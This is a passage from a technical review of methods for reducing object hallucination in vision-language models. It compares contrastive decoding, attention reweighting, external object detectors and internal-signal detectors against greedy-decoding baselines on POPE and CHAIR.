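For a yes/no question, the formula can be applied to a single number, the margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Suppose a picture contains no dog, but the margin for "Is there a dog?" is 0.5 in the normal run, which gives "yes" a probability of 62%. If the prior dominates the degraded run and the margin there is 1.5, the new margin is 0.5 + (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.5, and the answer correctly changes to "no".

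But if the noise hides so much that the model detects no animals at all, the degraded run may favour "no" by 2. The new margin is then 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 3, and the probability of the false "yes" rises to 95%.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense, since a token with a very low score in the normal run gains if its score in the degraded run is even lower. All three methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability in the normal run is below a fraction β (commonly 0.1) of the top token's.

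This constraint can improve answers without any contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a picture without a cell phone. Asked whether there is one, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cutoff is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, so the constraint removes "yes". Plain sampling would otherwise produce that wrong answer about once in 11 tries.

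### Better scores with more false objects

Yin and colleagues tested VCD and SID with greedy decoding, so narrower sampling could not explain any gain. On the random version of POPE with COCO images, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%.

Those figures are enough to work out how often the model hallucinated. Let r be the share of present objects that the model finds and f the share of absent objects that it falsely reports. Half of the questions concern each kind, so the share of "yes" answers Y and the accuracy A are

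Y = (r + f)/2 and A = (r + 1 − f)/2

and solving for r and f gives

r = Y + A − ½ and f = Y − A + ½.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy | VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| Present objects found | 76.3% | 85.0% |
| Absent objects reported | 2.1% | 7.8% |

VCD is meant to reduce hallucination, but in this version of the test it made hallucination almost four times as common. The model reported about 32 of the 1,500 absent objects with greedy decoding and about 117 with VCD. The score still rose because the model also found about 130 more of the 1,500 real objects with VCD. Someone who minds a missed object as much as a false one might welcome this trade.

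The later audit by Bendre and colleagues supports this. Their figures for all three versions of the test imply that VCD raised false reports from 5.7% to 13.2%, while accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0%.

The cause is the second possibility in the dog example. Yin and colleagues found that only 28.2% of the answers from VCD's degraded run alone were "yes". The noise had made the model miss objects rather than invent them. In another of their examples, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, and as noise increased, its answer fell to three, then two, then none. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes".

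Whether that helps depends on the model's starting bias. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too rarely on COCO pictures, but on the adversarial version with pictures from the GQA dataset, it already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%, and the implied share of absent objects that the model reported as present rose from 23.1% to 35.3%.

Yin and colleagues then built two crude methods for comparison, neither of which addresses hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO questions, the second method scored 89.6%, a point more than VCD. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the added instruction scored 90.2%, the closeness rule 90.0% and VCD 89.2%.

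Adding the contrastive step to greedy decoding increased hallucination in captions, where a bias towards "yes" doesn't help. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

### Sampling that behaves like greedy decoding

Most papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling. In Yin and colleagues' tests on COCO, switching LLaVA-1.5 from sampling to greedy decoding raised POPE accuracy by about 3.5 points, so a method that makes sampling greedier has a large advantage in such comparisons.

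They measured this by applying the plausibility constraint to ordinary sampling without any contrast. On the adversarial GQA questions, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, which overstates its effect on COCO. On the random COCO questions, sampling scored 83.6%, the constraint alone 85.4% and VCD 87.8%, so more than half of the gain came from the contrast. But the contrast again increased the share of "yes" answers, from 39.8% to 46.4%.

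Bendre and colleagues repeated the comparison on captions of 500 COCO pictures, with two newer models as well. These are their CHAIR-S results, in percent:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

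Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model, and it needs only one run. For the two newer models, the constraint without the contrast did far better than either complete method, so the contrast undid most of the constraint's benefit.

### Whether the correction tracks hallucination

Despite these scores, the correction might still contain a useful signal that a better method could exploit. Bendre and colleagues looked for one using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions. For every question the model answered "yes", they measured how strongly the correction pushed the model away from that answer, then tested whether the push was stronger for false answers than for correct ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" gets a stronger push than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means the correction separates the two no better than chance.

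VCD scored 0.523, with a confidence interval that includes chance level (0.5), and it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". ICD scored 0.639 and SID 0.691, which is better than chance but of little practical use. SID moved both groups towards "yes", but moved the false answers less. ICD moved the two groups apart by only 0.11 on the logit scale, while the typical answer was 3.16 away from the boundary between "yes" and "no".

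The test could have detected a real effect, because a correction that the researchers built from a probe for the object's presence scored about 0.89. The probe was accurate by the eighth of the decoder's 32 layers, so the model had the information that a selective correction would need. The degraded runs also retained most of that information, and the subtraction largely cancelled it.

As a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with a single constant added to the "yes" margin of every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the contrastive methods. They chose that constant on the test questions, which slightly inflates its score. But an untuned constant, equal to VCD's average shift, still scored 86.48%, compared with 85.04% for VCD itself. Adding a positive constant therefore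 scored higher than methods designed to remove false objects, even though it can only change "no" to "yes" and so cannot remove any.

For captions, the equivalent control replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR-S from 57.2 to 51.4 for VCD and from 51.8 to 51.5 for SID. The noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, which is close to sampling with the constraint alone, so VCD's correction was worse than almost no correction.

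Another of their arguments is weaker because it considers only the object words the model wrote. They report that, among these words, the contrast had raised the scores of false objects more often than it lowered them. But a raised score makes a word more likely to appear, so this sample overrepresents raised scores. They also examined the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, which is fairer. There, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of false ones in all three models, by 0.3 to 0.7 logits on average. Since only relative scores matter, this slightly favors real objects, although SID still did worse than greedy decoding. VCD and ICD showed almost no difference between real and false objects.

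The audits therefore show that three particular ways of degrading the second run do little or nothing to reduce hallucination. A better-designed contrast might still work, and several teams have since tried to build one. Any such method has to outperform both greedy decoding and a control that changes the scores without using the image.

### NoLan and the effect of doubling the scores

NoLan, by Ren and colleagues, removes the image from the second run altogether, so the subtraction targets the language prior directly. The simple version uses α = 1. NoLan-Plus adjusts α for each token and subtracts more when the two runs give similar probabilities, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the prior is in control:

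α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the runs, one in each direction.

In practice, α hardly varies. The average reported divergences give an α of about 1.59 for wrong answers and about 1.45 for correct ones. The adjustment also cannot help in the case it was designed for. If the two runs give identical scores, their difference is zero, and multiplying it by a larger α changes nothing.

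NoLan has no plausibility constraint, but it can imitate greedy decoding in another way. If the text-only run scores "yes" and "no" about equally, subtracting its scores leaves the normal margin multiplied by 1 + α, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α). In the cell-phone example, doubling the margin would cut the chance of a false "yes" from 8.8% to 0.9% without any new information about the picture. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's text-only answers were right 47.6% of the time, so the text-only run does seem to add little beyond noise. Ren and colleagues also found that NoLan made the model's probabilities more concentrated, which they present as reduced uncertainty, but lowering the temperature would also concentrate them.

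Their baseline was sampling, with no greedy decoding and no structureless control. The greedy results of Yin and colleagues for the same models and the same COCO test allow a rough comparison:

| Model and POPE version | Present objects found: greedy | NoLan-Plus | Absent objects reported: greedy | NoLan-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 76.3% | 76.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 76.2% | 76.1% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
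| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 76.2% | 76.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 75.4% | 80.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 75.4% | 80.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 75.3% | 80.7% | 6.7% | 10.9% |

NoLan-Plus performs almost the same as greedy decoding on the 7B model. On the 13B model, its accuracy is up to two points higher, but on every version it also reports more objects that aren't in the image. The figures come from two laboratories, so small differences mean little, but the close match on the 7B model is unlikely to be due to chance.

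The pattern is starker for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newest models that Ren and colleagues tested. NoLan-Plus raised its accuracy on the random version from 83.7% to 88.6%. But the precision and recall imply that the share of absent objects the model reported as present also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4%, or from about 8 to 96 of the 1,500. On the smaller 3B model, that share fell from 7.3% to 5.9%.

Removing the prior can also damage the writing. In one example that Ren and colleagues chose to illustrate NoLan-Plus, the model describes a picture of coffee mugs and adds that the mugs cover another coffee mug "and some ears".

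### Choosing where to contrast

A more elaborate method tries to control which part of the picture the contrast depends on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, argue that earlier methods damage the whole picture, or parts unrelated to the question, and don't control which region either run looks at. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads the picture and the question once. From the decoder's middle layers, software selects six attention heads (the units that each compute their own set of attention weights) that focus strongly on a compact part of the image. It averages them into a map of the relevant evidence.
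2. For the second run, it covers the regions that score above average on this map with a flat colour.
3. In the last seven layers, it raises both runs' attention to the mapped regions.
4. If the two runs' predictions are similar, it adds their logits. If they differ strongly, it subtracts as in ordinary contrastive decoding.

In the experiments behind this design, Li and colleagues used the adversarial COCO questions to look for a real object that might have led LLaVA-1.5 to report an absent one. Masking that object corrected 23.5% of 136 selected false answers, while masking an equal area elsewhere corrected only 2.2%. In those cases the model had used the image but relied on the wrong object, such as a motorcycle when the question was about a bicycle, so subtracting a language prior doesn't address the error directly.

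The main results look good. On COCO pictures, LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.9%. With captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0 to 48.4. This drop did not come from saying less, since the captions became slightly longer and covered 78.6% of the real objects, up from 71.1%.

But the baseline throughout was sampling at a temperature of 1, and several parts of the method make sampling greedier. When the two runs agree, the software adds three times the second run's logits to the first run's. This multiplies the logits by four, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.25. The plausibility constraint uses a β of 0.4, which removes any yes/no answer with a probability below about 29%.

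Li and colleagues don't report greedy decoding, but their preliminary experiments allow an estimate of its score. If the answer with the higher logit is counted as the model's choice, LLaVA-1.5 correctly rejected 1,047 of the 1,500 absent objects and found 1,200 of the 1,263 present objects that remained visible after preprocessing. Greedy decoding would score 82.4% if the model found the other 237 present objects at the same rate, and 78.9% if it found only half of them. Sampling scored 75.9% on these questions and the full method 81.4%, so greedy decoding probably accounts for more than half of the full method's gain over sampling, and possibly all of it.

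The evidence on newer models is also inconclusive. Across five of them and two caption lengths, the method lowered CHAIR-S by 3.6 points on average, and the captions mentioned more real objects. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the longer captions, it lowered CHAIR-S by 5.0 points. Bendre and colleagues lowered the same model's CHAIR-S by 8.4 points just by switching from sampling to greedy decoding, although they allowed much longer captions.

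### Separate runs for separate causes

Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, observe that removing the image changes the predictions less as a caption grows. By the end, a run without the image predicts nearly the same words as the normal run, so subtracting it has little effect. *CRoPS* therefore uses two degraded runs. One keeps only the least-attended image tokens, as SID does. The other removes the image and the most-attended words of the prompt and of the caption so far. *CRoPS* gives this second run more weight as the caption gets longer.

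On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CRoPS lowered CHAIR-S from 57.0 with sampling to 39.5. Anand and colleagues also tested beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several partial captions and finally picks the most probable, and it scored 50.7. Bendre and colleagues report 50.0 for greedy decoding on the same model, and their sampling figure is close to Anand and colleagues'. CRoPS therefore appears to beat greedy decoding by about ten points, a far larger margin than that of any other method considered here.

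Shorter captions don't seem to explain the difference. The captions covered 76.3% of the real objects, compared with 75.0% under sampling. The number of objects per caption also seems to have hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.7, if we apply the rough formula from the discussion of markers to the two CHAIR scores.

Anand and colleagues also included something close to a structureless control. Using the text-deprived run with no image, they compared removing the most-attended words with removing the same number of words at random. CHAIR-S was 43.2 with the most-attended words removed and 50.7 with random words removed, which was no better than beam search, so the choice of words mattered. This is the best evidence that a contrast can do more than sharpen the probabilities, although random deletion damages the text in its own way and isn't the same as adding noise to the scores.

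It is less clear why the method works. Anand and colleagues attribute late hallucinations to the model's reliance on earlier text. But subtracting a run that lacks the important words favours tokens that depend on those words, which should strengthen that reliance.

The gains were also smaller on newer models. CHAIR-S fell from 37.4 to 33.2 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 33.2 to 26.9 for Qwen2-VL. Bendre and colleagues obtained reductions in the same range on other recent models from greedy decoding alone. On POPE, CRoPS scored about two points higher than sampling for each of the three models that Anand and colleagues tested. LLaVA-1.5 gained more than that from greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' tests. The main evidence for CRoPS is therefore its results on long captions from a 2023 model.

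### Raising attention to the image

Other methods intervene earlier, in the attention weights. PAI (short for "Pay Attention to Image") changes the attention logit g of each image token, the raw score that a softmax later turns into an attention weight, to

g + α|g|

With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies that token's weight before normalisation by about 2.7. PAI then subtracts the logits of a text-only run, so it is partly a contrastive method.

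The attention weights in each head add up to one, so increasing the image's share reduces the text's. Suppose the image tokens hold 20% of a head's attention. If the change multiplies their weights by 2.7 and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one, the image's share rises to 40% and the text's falls from 80% to 60%. The decoder uses its attention to the text to keep sentences grammatical and avoid repetition, so a strong adjustment can harm fluency.

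It can also change how a head ranks patches. Li and colleagues use the same formula with α = 3 in the most relevant regions. This raises a score of 1 to 4 but a score of −3 to 6, so a patch that had received almost no attention now receives more than one that had scored higher.

Tests by Anand and colleagues show that this approach can improve a hallucination score while making the model worse. ClearSight, a method that strengthens attention to the image, lowered CHAIR-S for Qwen2-VL from 33.2 to 13.5, by far the best score for that model. But the captions named far fewer objects, covering only 38.2% of the real ones, down from 68.1%, and the share of named objects that were false rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%. Accuracy on POPE fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. On LLaVA-1.5, the same method had little effect.

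PAI does no such damage on POPE, but it doesn't beat greedy decoding there. Ren and colleagues list its accuracy on the random COCO questions as 86.3%, below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues measured for greedy decoding with the same model. In their comparison, Ren and colleagues list NoLan-Plus well ahead at 88.8%, but this matches the score they report elsewhere for a differently worded question. With the usual wording, they report about 87%.

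Directing attention to the right place should work better than raising it everywhere. Veikherman and colleagues took the locations from human annotations, while Li and colleagues estimated them with a map. The map's highest point fell inside the correct object's box 63.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for an average over all attention heads. Adding the attention step to the rest of Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 80.4% to 81.4% and lowered CHAIR-S from 21.4 to 20.6, but both changes are small enough to be noise.

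### Computing time

Greedy decoding takes no longer than sampling, but running the model a second time slows generation considerably. On the same graphics card, Ren and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds per token for ordinary sampling, 0.63 for NoLan-Plus and 0.75 for VCD. NoLan is faster than VCD because its second run has no image tokens to process.

Anand and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5 on the CHAIR captions:

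| Decoding | Time (seconds) | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 215 | 57.0 |
| SID | 510 | 48.9 |
| Beam search, five beams | 531 | 50.7 |
| VCD | 550 | 53.3 |
| CRoPS | 652 | 39.5 |
| OPERA | 1,947 | 49.1 |

OPERA extends beam search by penalising partial captions in which attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, and it can go back and choose different words. It took almost four times as long as plain beam search and lowered CHAIR-S by 1.6 points. CRoPS took three times as long as sampling, which may be acceptable for someone who has to use LLaVA-1.5 for long descriptions. For a newer open model, greedy decoding is the better first choice, since none of these methods has clearly outperformed it on such models.

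## Checking the answer with a second vision system

Unlike a change in decoding, a separate object detector can supply visual evidence that the model's own encoder lost.

A second vision system may also avoid the model's particular mistakes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Evidence Prompting Mitigates Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared objects that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated on POPE with objects it did not. The hallucinated objects matched their pictures more closely than the others did by CLIP's similarity measure. In one picture, a baseball bat led the model to report a sports ball. CLIP is also LLaVA-1.5's encoder, so a check based on CLIP would tend to repeat such mistakes.

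### Rewriting the finished answer

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built an early correction program from three existing models. Given the sentence "The man is wearing a black hat", Woodpecker works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects, "man" and "hat".
2. Woodpecker asks whether each object is there and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as the hat's colour.
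3. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any object name, answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, a question-answering model, answers the others.
4. Software turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no hat".
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the sentence to agree with these statements and adds the coordinates of each object.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and each version of the POPE test had only 300 questions. On the random version, four models started with accuracies of 54.7%, 62.0%, 72.3% and 86.0%. After correction, they scored 85.3%, 86.3%, 86.7% and 87.7%. Because such different models ended up so close together, their corrected scores mostly reflect the checker. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that always answers "yes", and 79.2% of the corrected answers were right.

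LLaVA, the strongest of the four models, gained the least. Judging by its precision and recall, Woodpecker cut LLaVA's false "yes" answers from 18 to 5 out of 150, but also made it deny eight more objects that were present.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance*, tried Woodpecker on short captions. It lowered CHAIR-S from 26.1% to 19.5% for the first LLaVA, but the figure rose from 7.5% to 8.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Woodpecker therefore showed no benefit for LLaVA-1.5, but the increase amounts to only two of the 200 captions corrected per model, too few to show harm. Woodpecker can also add errors. In the caption for one bedroom picture, it removed a book that wasn't there but described two beds where there was one.

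LURE, another correction method from 2023, masks doubtful words and uses a specially trained version of MiniGPT-4 to correct the description. It raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 7.5% to 38.9%, largely because it wrote long descriptions even when the user had asked for short ones. When Zhao and colleagues cut its output to the original number of sentences, CHAIR-S was still 18.4%. LURE also answered POPE's yes/no questions with descriptions, so the researchers couldn't score it on that test.

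### Giving the detector's findings to the model

MARINE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, uses the detector while the model is writing. DETR, a detector with a fixed list of categories, finds the objects in the picture. The VLM then runs twice for each token, once normally and once with the list of objects added to the prompt. If z is a token's log-probability in the normal run and z_d its log-probability in the run with the list, the new score is

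z_new = (1 − γ)z + γz_d

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the list. Suppose "fork" leads its nearest rival by 1 in the normal run but trails it by 2 when the model has the list. With γ = 0.5, "fork" trails by 0.5, and greedy decoding picks the rival.

The two weights add up to one, so if the list makes no difference, the scores stay the same. MARINE therefore doesn't sharpen the probabilities as NoLan does when its second run is uninformative.

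Zhao and colleagues tested MARINE on the adversarial version of POPE, and also with a perfect list taken from COCO's annotations. Their accuracy figures and shares of "yes" answers imply these rates of absent objects reported as present:

| Model | Greedy | List from DETR | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.2% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.8% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 49.9% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
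| MiniGPT-v2 | 11.8% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

With MARINE, LLaVA-1.5 reported about two thirds fewer absent objects and still found about 91% of the real ones. None of the contrastive methods achieved a similar result. But the baseline here was strongly biased towards answering "yes". In the audit by Yin, Si and Wang, the same model with greedy decoding reported slightly fewer absent objects than it did here with MARINE, so MARINE's advantage over that baseline is in finding more real objects. The test also suits DETR unusually well, because DETR learned from COCO photographs with the same 80 categories.

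The last column shows that mPLUG-Owl2 answered "yes" for four in ten absent objects even with a perfect list in the prompt. Software that looked up the answer in the list would have made no errors. Supplying the missing evidence therefore isn't always enough, because the decoder can fail to use evidence in text as well as in images.

The main effect on captions was better coverage. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S stayed at 7.5%, but the captions covered 60.7% of the real objects, up from 40.9%.

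Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a less reliable detector by varying the confidence threshold at which DETR listed an object. A lower threshold gave longer lists with more mistakes. LLaVA's captions then covered more real objects but could also contain more false ones. The version published in 2025 can combine several vision models, which Zhao and colleagues say makes the guidance more reliable.

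Visual Evidence Prompting, a simpler method from Li, Huang and colleagues, uses DETR to detect objects and RelTR to detect relations between them. Software writes the findings into the prompt before the user's question, for example "You can see 1 dog, 1 cup, dog near cup in the image". This amounts to MARINE with γ = 1 and different wording, and it needs only one run. It also works with commercial models whose logits users can't access.

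| Model | POPE, adversarial | With evidence | Relation questions | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.2% | 87.4% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.9% | 89.4% | 70.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4V | 82.2% | 86.4% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.4% | 87.3% | 69.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3 | 75.4% | 87.5% | 69.6% | 70.6% |

The POPE scores again moved closer together. The three commercial models, all now long out of date, went from seven points apart to about one, as we would expect if they largely followed DETR. On relation questions, the evidence helped LLaVA-1.5 considerably and the stronger models very little. It also helped less with free descriptions. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of named objects that weren't in the image fell from 8.1% to 6.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 7.0% to 6.8% for GPT-4V.

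### Making the detector's verdict more reliable

A detector that accepts any object name returns a score for each region of the picture, and the score depends on the wording of the query. Background texture can also produce a high score for an absent object. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to filter out these false detections by querying the detector about each object in four ways, such as "dog", "a photo of dog" and "dog in the scene". If the picture contains a dog, all four queries should select roughly the same region.

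Their score combines four numbers:

S = √(s × ρ × u × d)

Here s is the average of the best detection scores, and ρ is the share of queries whose best boxes belong to the largest overlapping group. Within that group, u is the average overlap of the boxes, and d measures how clearly each best box beat the runner-up.

Suppose s is 0.5 for both a real dog and a false alarm. For the real dog, all four boxes agree, with u = 0.9 and d = 0.8, so S is 0.60. For the false alarm, only two boxes agree, with u and d both 0.6, so S is 0.30. A threshold between 0.30 and 0.60 keeps the real dog in the caption and deletes the false one.

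This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.4% to 32.8% and CHAIR-I from 13.8% to 8.2%. The software edits captions that the model has already written, so a change in decoding can't explain the gain. Mentioning fewer objects might explain it, so Ren and colleagues tested this by deleting the same number of objects at random. CHAIR-S fell to 43.4%, so deletion alone could account for about a third of the improvement in CHAIR-S, and the choice of what to delete accounts for the rest.

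Most of the improvement comes from the detector. Averaging its scores over the four queries, without checking the regions, gave a CHAIR-S of 33.0% and a CHAIR-I of 8.8%, almost as good as the full method. Checking captions added only 16% to the running time.

For yes/no questions, the method measures how far the score is from a threshold, scales that distance, and adds it to the model's margin between "yes" and "no". On 3,000 adversarial questions about GQA pictures, a moderate setting corrected 240 of LLaVA-1.5's errors and introduced 109 new ones. A stronger setting made the model wrongly answer "no" about many more objects that were in the pictures. On the easier random questions, average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%, because the model was already doing well and the detector introduced more errors than it corrected.

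### Detecting errors from the model's own signals

Some methods look for signs of hallucination inside the VLM as it generates text, so they don't need a separate detector. Attention is a popular signal, because if a model attends little to the image while writing "dog", the word may not be based on the image.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that this signal is misleading. In LLaVA-1.5's captions of 5,000 COCO pictures, true objects received more image attention on average than hallucinated ones. But at most positions in the caption, the hallucinated objects received as much or more, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

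An invented example shows how it arises. Suppose that true objects receive an attention of 0.50 early in a caption and 0.20 late in it, while false objects receive 0.55 and 0.25. If 80% of the true objects come early, their average is 0.44. If only 30% of the false objects do, their average is 0.34. The true objects have the higher average only because more of them come early.

Captions also repeat true objects more often than false ones, and first mentions receive more image attention than later ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between true and false objects largely disappeared.

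HaloProbe therefore uses two small trained networks. One estimates the probability g that an object is real from its position and number of mentions alone. The other examines the attention of individual heads and the decoder's confidence. It learns from data balanced so that position and repetition can't predict the answer, and outputs a probability f. The combined probability is

p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

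If the internal signals suggest an error (f = 0.3) but the object appears early and several times (g = 0.9), p is about 0.79. If the object's position is uninformative (g = 0.5), p stays at 0.3.

Zohrabi and colleagues use this score in two ways, neither of which changes the VLM's weights or internal calculations. In the first, the VLM writes five continuations of about 20 tokens each, software keeps the one with the best score, and the process repeats. In the second, software marks the suspected objects in a finished caption and GPT-5 removes them.

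| Model | CHAIR-S, greedy | After removal by GPT-5 | CHAIR-S, beam search | Choosing continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 17.6% | 52.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 12.2% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 16.6% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

These are large gains over a greedy baseline on fairly recent models, and the decoding methods did not achieve them. F1, which here combines the accuracy and coverage of the objects named, stayed about the same or rose slightly. If precision is one minus CHAIR-I, removal by GPT-5 lowered coverage by about five points for LLaVA-1.5 and less than two for Qwen3-VL.

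But much of the success with finished captions came from position and repetition. Without those features, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S after removal rose from 17.6% to 37.4%. When choosing between continuations, it rose only from 25.2% to 29.2%, as expected, since the competing continuations cover the same stretch of the caption and position can hardly separate them. The result for continuations is therefore better evidence that the internal signals carry information about the picture.

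How far can position alone go? Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven detection methods with a rule that simply treats later words as more suspect. The figures are ROC-AUCs in percent:

| Model | Word position alone | Best of seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 89.1 |
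| InternVL2-8B | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.7 | 80.2 |

For the older models, a rule that ignored the picture did about as well as any of the methods. HaloProbe reached 93.5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its test included repeated mentions, which are usually true and so make the task easier. Chen and colleagues scored only first mentions.

They also replaced each picture with a blank grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that uses the picture should then fail. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention-based methods performed almost as well as before. The methods based on output probabilities fell to chance or below.

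In another test, Chen and colleagues asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. False objects then appeared earlier in its descriptions, and the two attention methods fell almost to chance. An application that describes hazards for a blind user might well use this kind of prompt. The team recommends that researchers compare every new detector with word position and measure how much it depends on the image. Weak detectors can still be useful in combination. Adding all seven methods to word position raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.51 to 0.71.

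### What a checker removes and what it costs

Let h be the share of a model's statements that are false. Let R be the detector's recall, the chance that it finds an object that is present, and F its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports one that is absent. If software deletes every statement that the detector doesn't support, then

- false statements left = hF
- true statements lost = (1 − h)(1 − R)
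- new share of false statements = hF / (hF + (1 − h)R)

Take an invented detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and apply it to 1,000 statements from each of three models:

| False at the start | False removed | False left | True lost | Share false afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 224 | 56 | 72 | 8.0% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 92 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 0.5% |

The first row is close to LLaVA-1.5's rate on ordinary photographs, and the second is typical of the newer open models that Hsu and colleagues tested. The checker removes four fifths of the errors each time. For LLaVA-1.5 it removes three false statements for every true one lost, but for the newer model it deletes more true statements than false ones. The two balance when

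h = (1 − R) / ((1 − R) + (1 − F))

which is 11% for this detector. Below that rate, deletion makes sense only if a false statement does more harm than a lost true one. In the last row it would have to do about six times as much harm. Someone who catalogues holiday photographs wouldn't accept that trade, but someone who checks whether safety equipment is present might.

HaloProbe's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it catches about 61% of hallucinated mentions and wrongly flags about 4% of true ones. On the model with 80 false statements in 1,000, it would remove 49 false statements and 39 true ones. It catches fewer errors than the invented detector, but it needs a lower error rate to break even: it removes as many false statements as true ones when about 6% of statements are false. For a model that makes few errors, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every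 error.

The calculation assumes that F is the same for every absent object, but it is higher for plausible ones. After Woodpecker's corrections, LLaVA still reported 3% of the absent objects as present in the random version of POPE and 16% in the adversarial version. VLMs mostly hallucinate plausible objects, so developers should measure F on the model's actual mistakes. They can also reduce the harm from the checker's errors by flagging doubtful statements for the user instead of deleting them.

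A checker can therefore be enough in practice, even though the model itself still makes the errors. It works best when the detector can recognize the objects involved, and when the model is fairly weak or naming an absent object has serious consequences.

### Errors outside the detector's reach

DETR can't correct a model that calls the pirate's eagle a parrot, because COCO has only one label for birds. An open-vocabulary detector accepts the word "parrot", but it might match the word to the eagle. The verification method of Ren, Gao and colleagues tests only whether an object is present, so a caption that gives one dog the wrong colour, or describes it as two dogs, passes the check. If the image contains several dogs and the four queries select different ones, the result can count against a true statement.

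Woodpecker can also check the number, colour and position of objects. In tests scored out of 200, it raised LLaVA's score from 95 to 160 on counting and from 78 to 155 on colour, but only from 53 to 55 on position. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 was poor at identifying positions and that GPT-3.5 may not have interpreted the box coordinates correctly.

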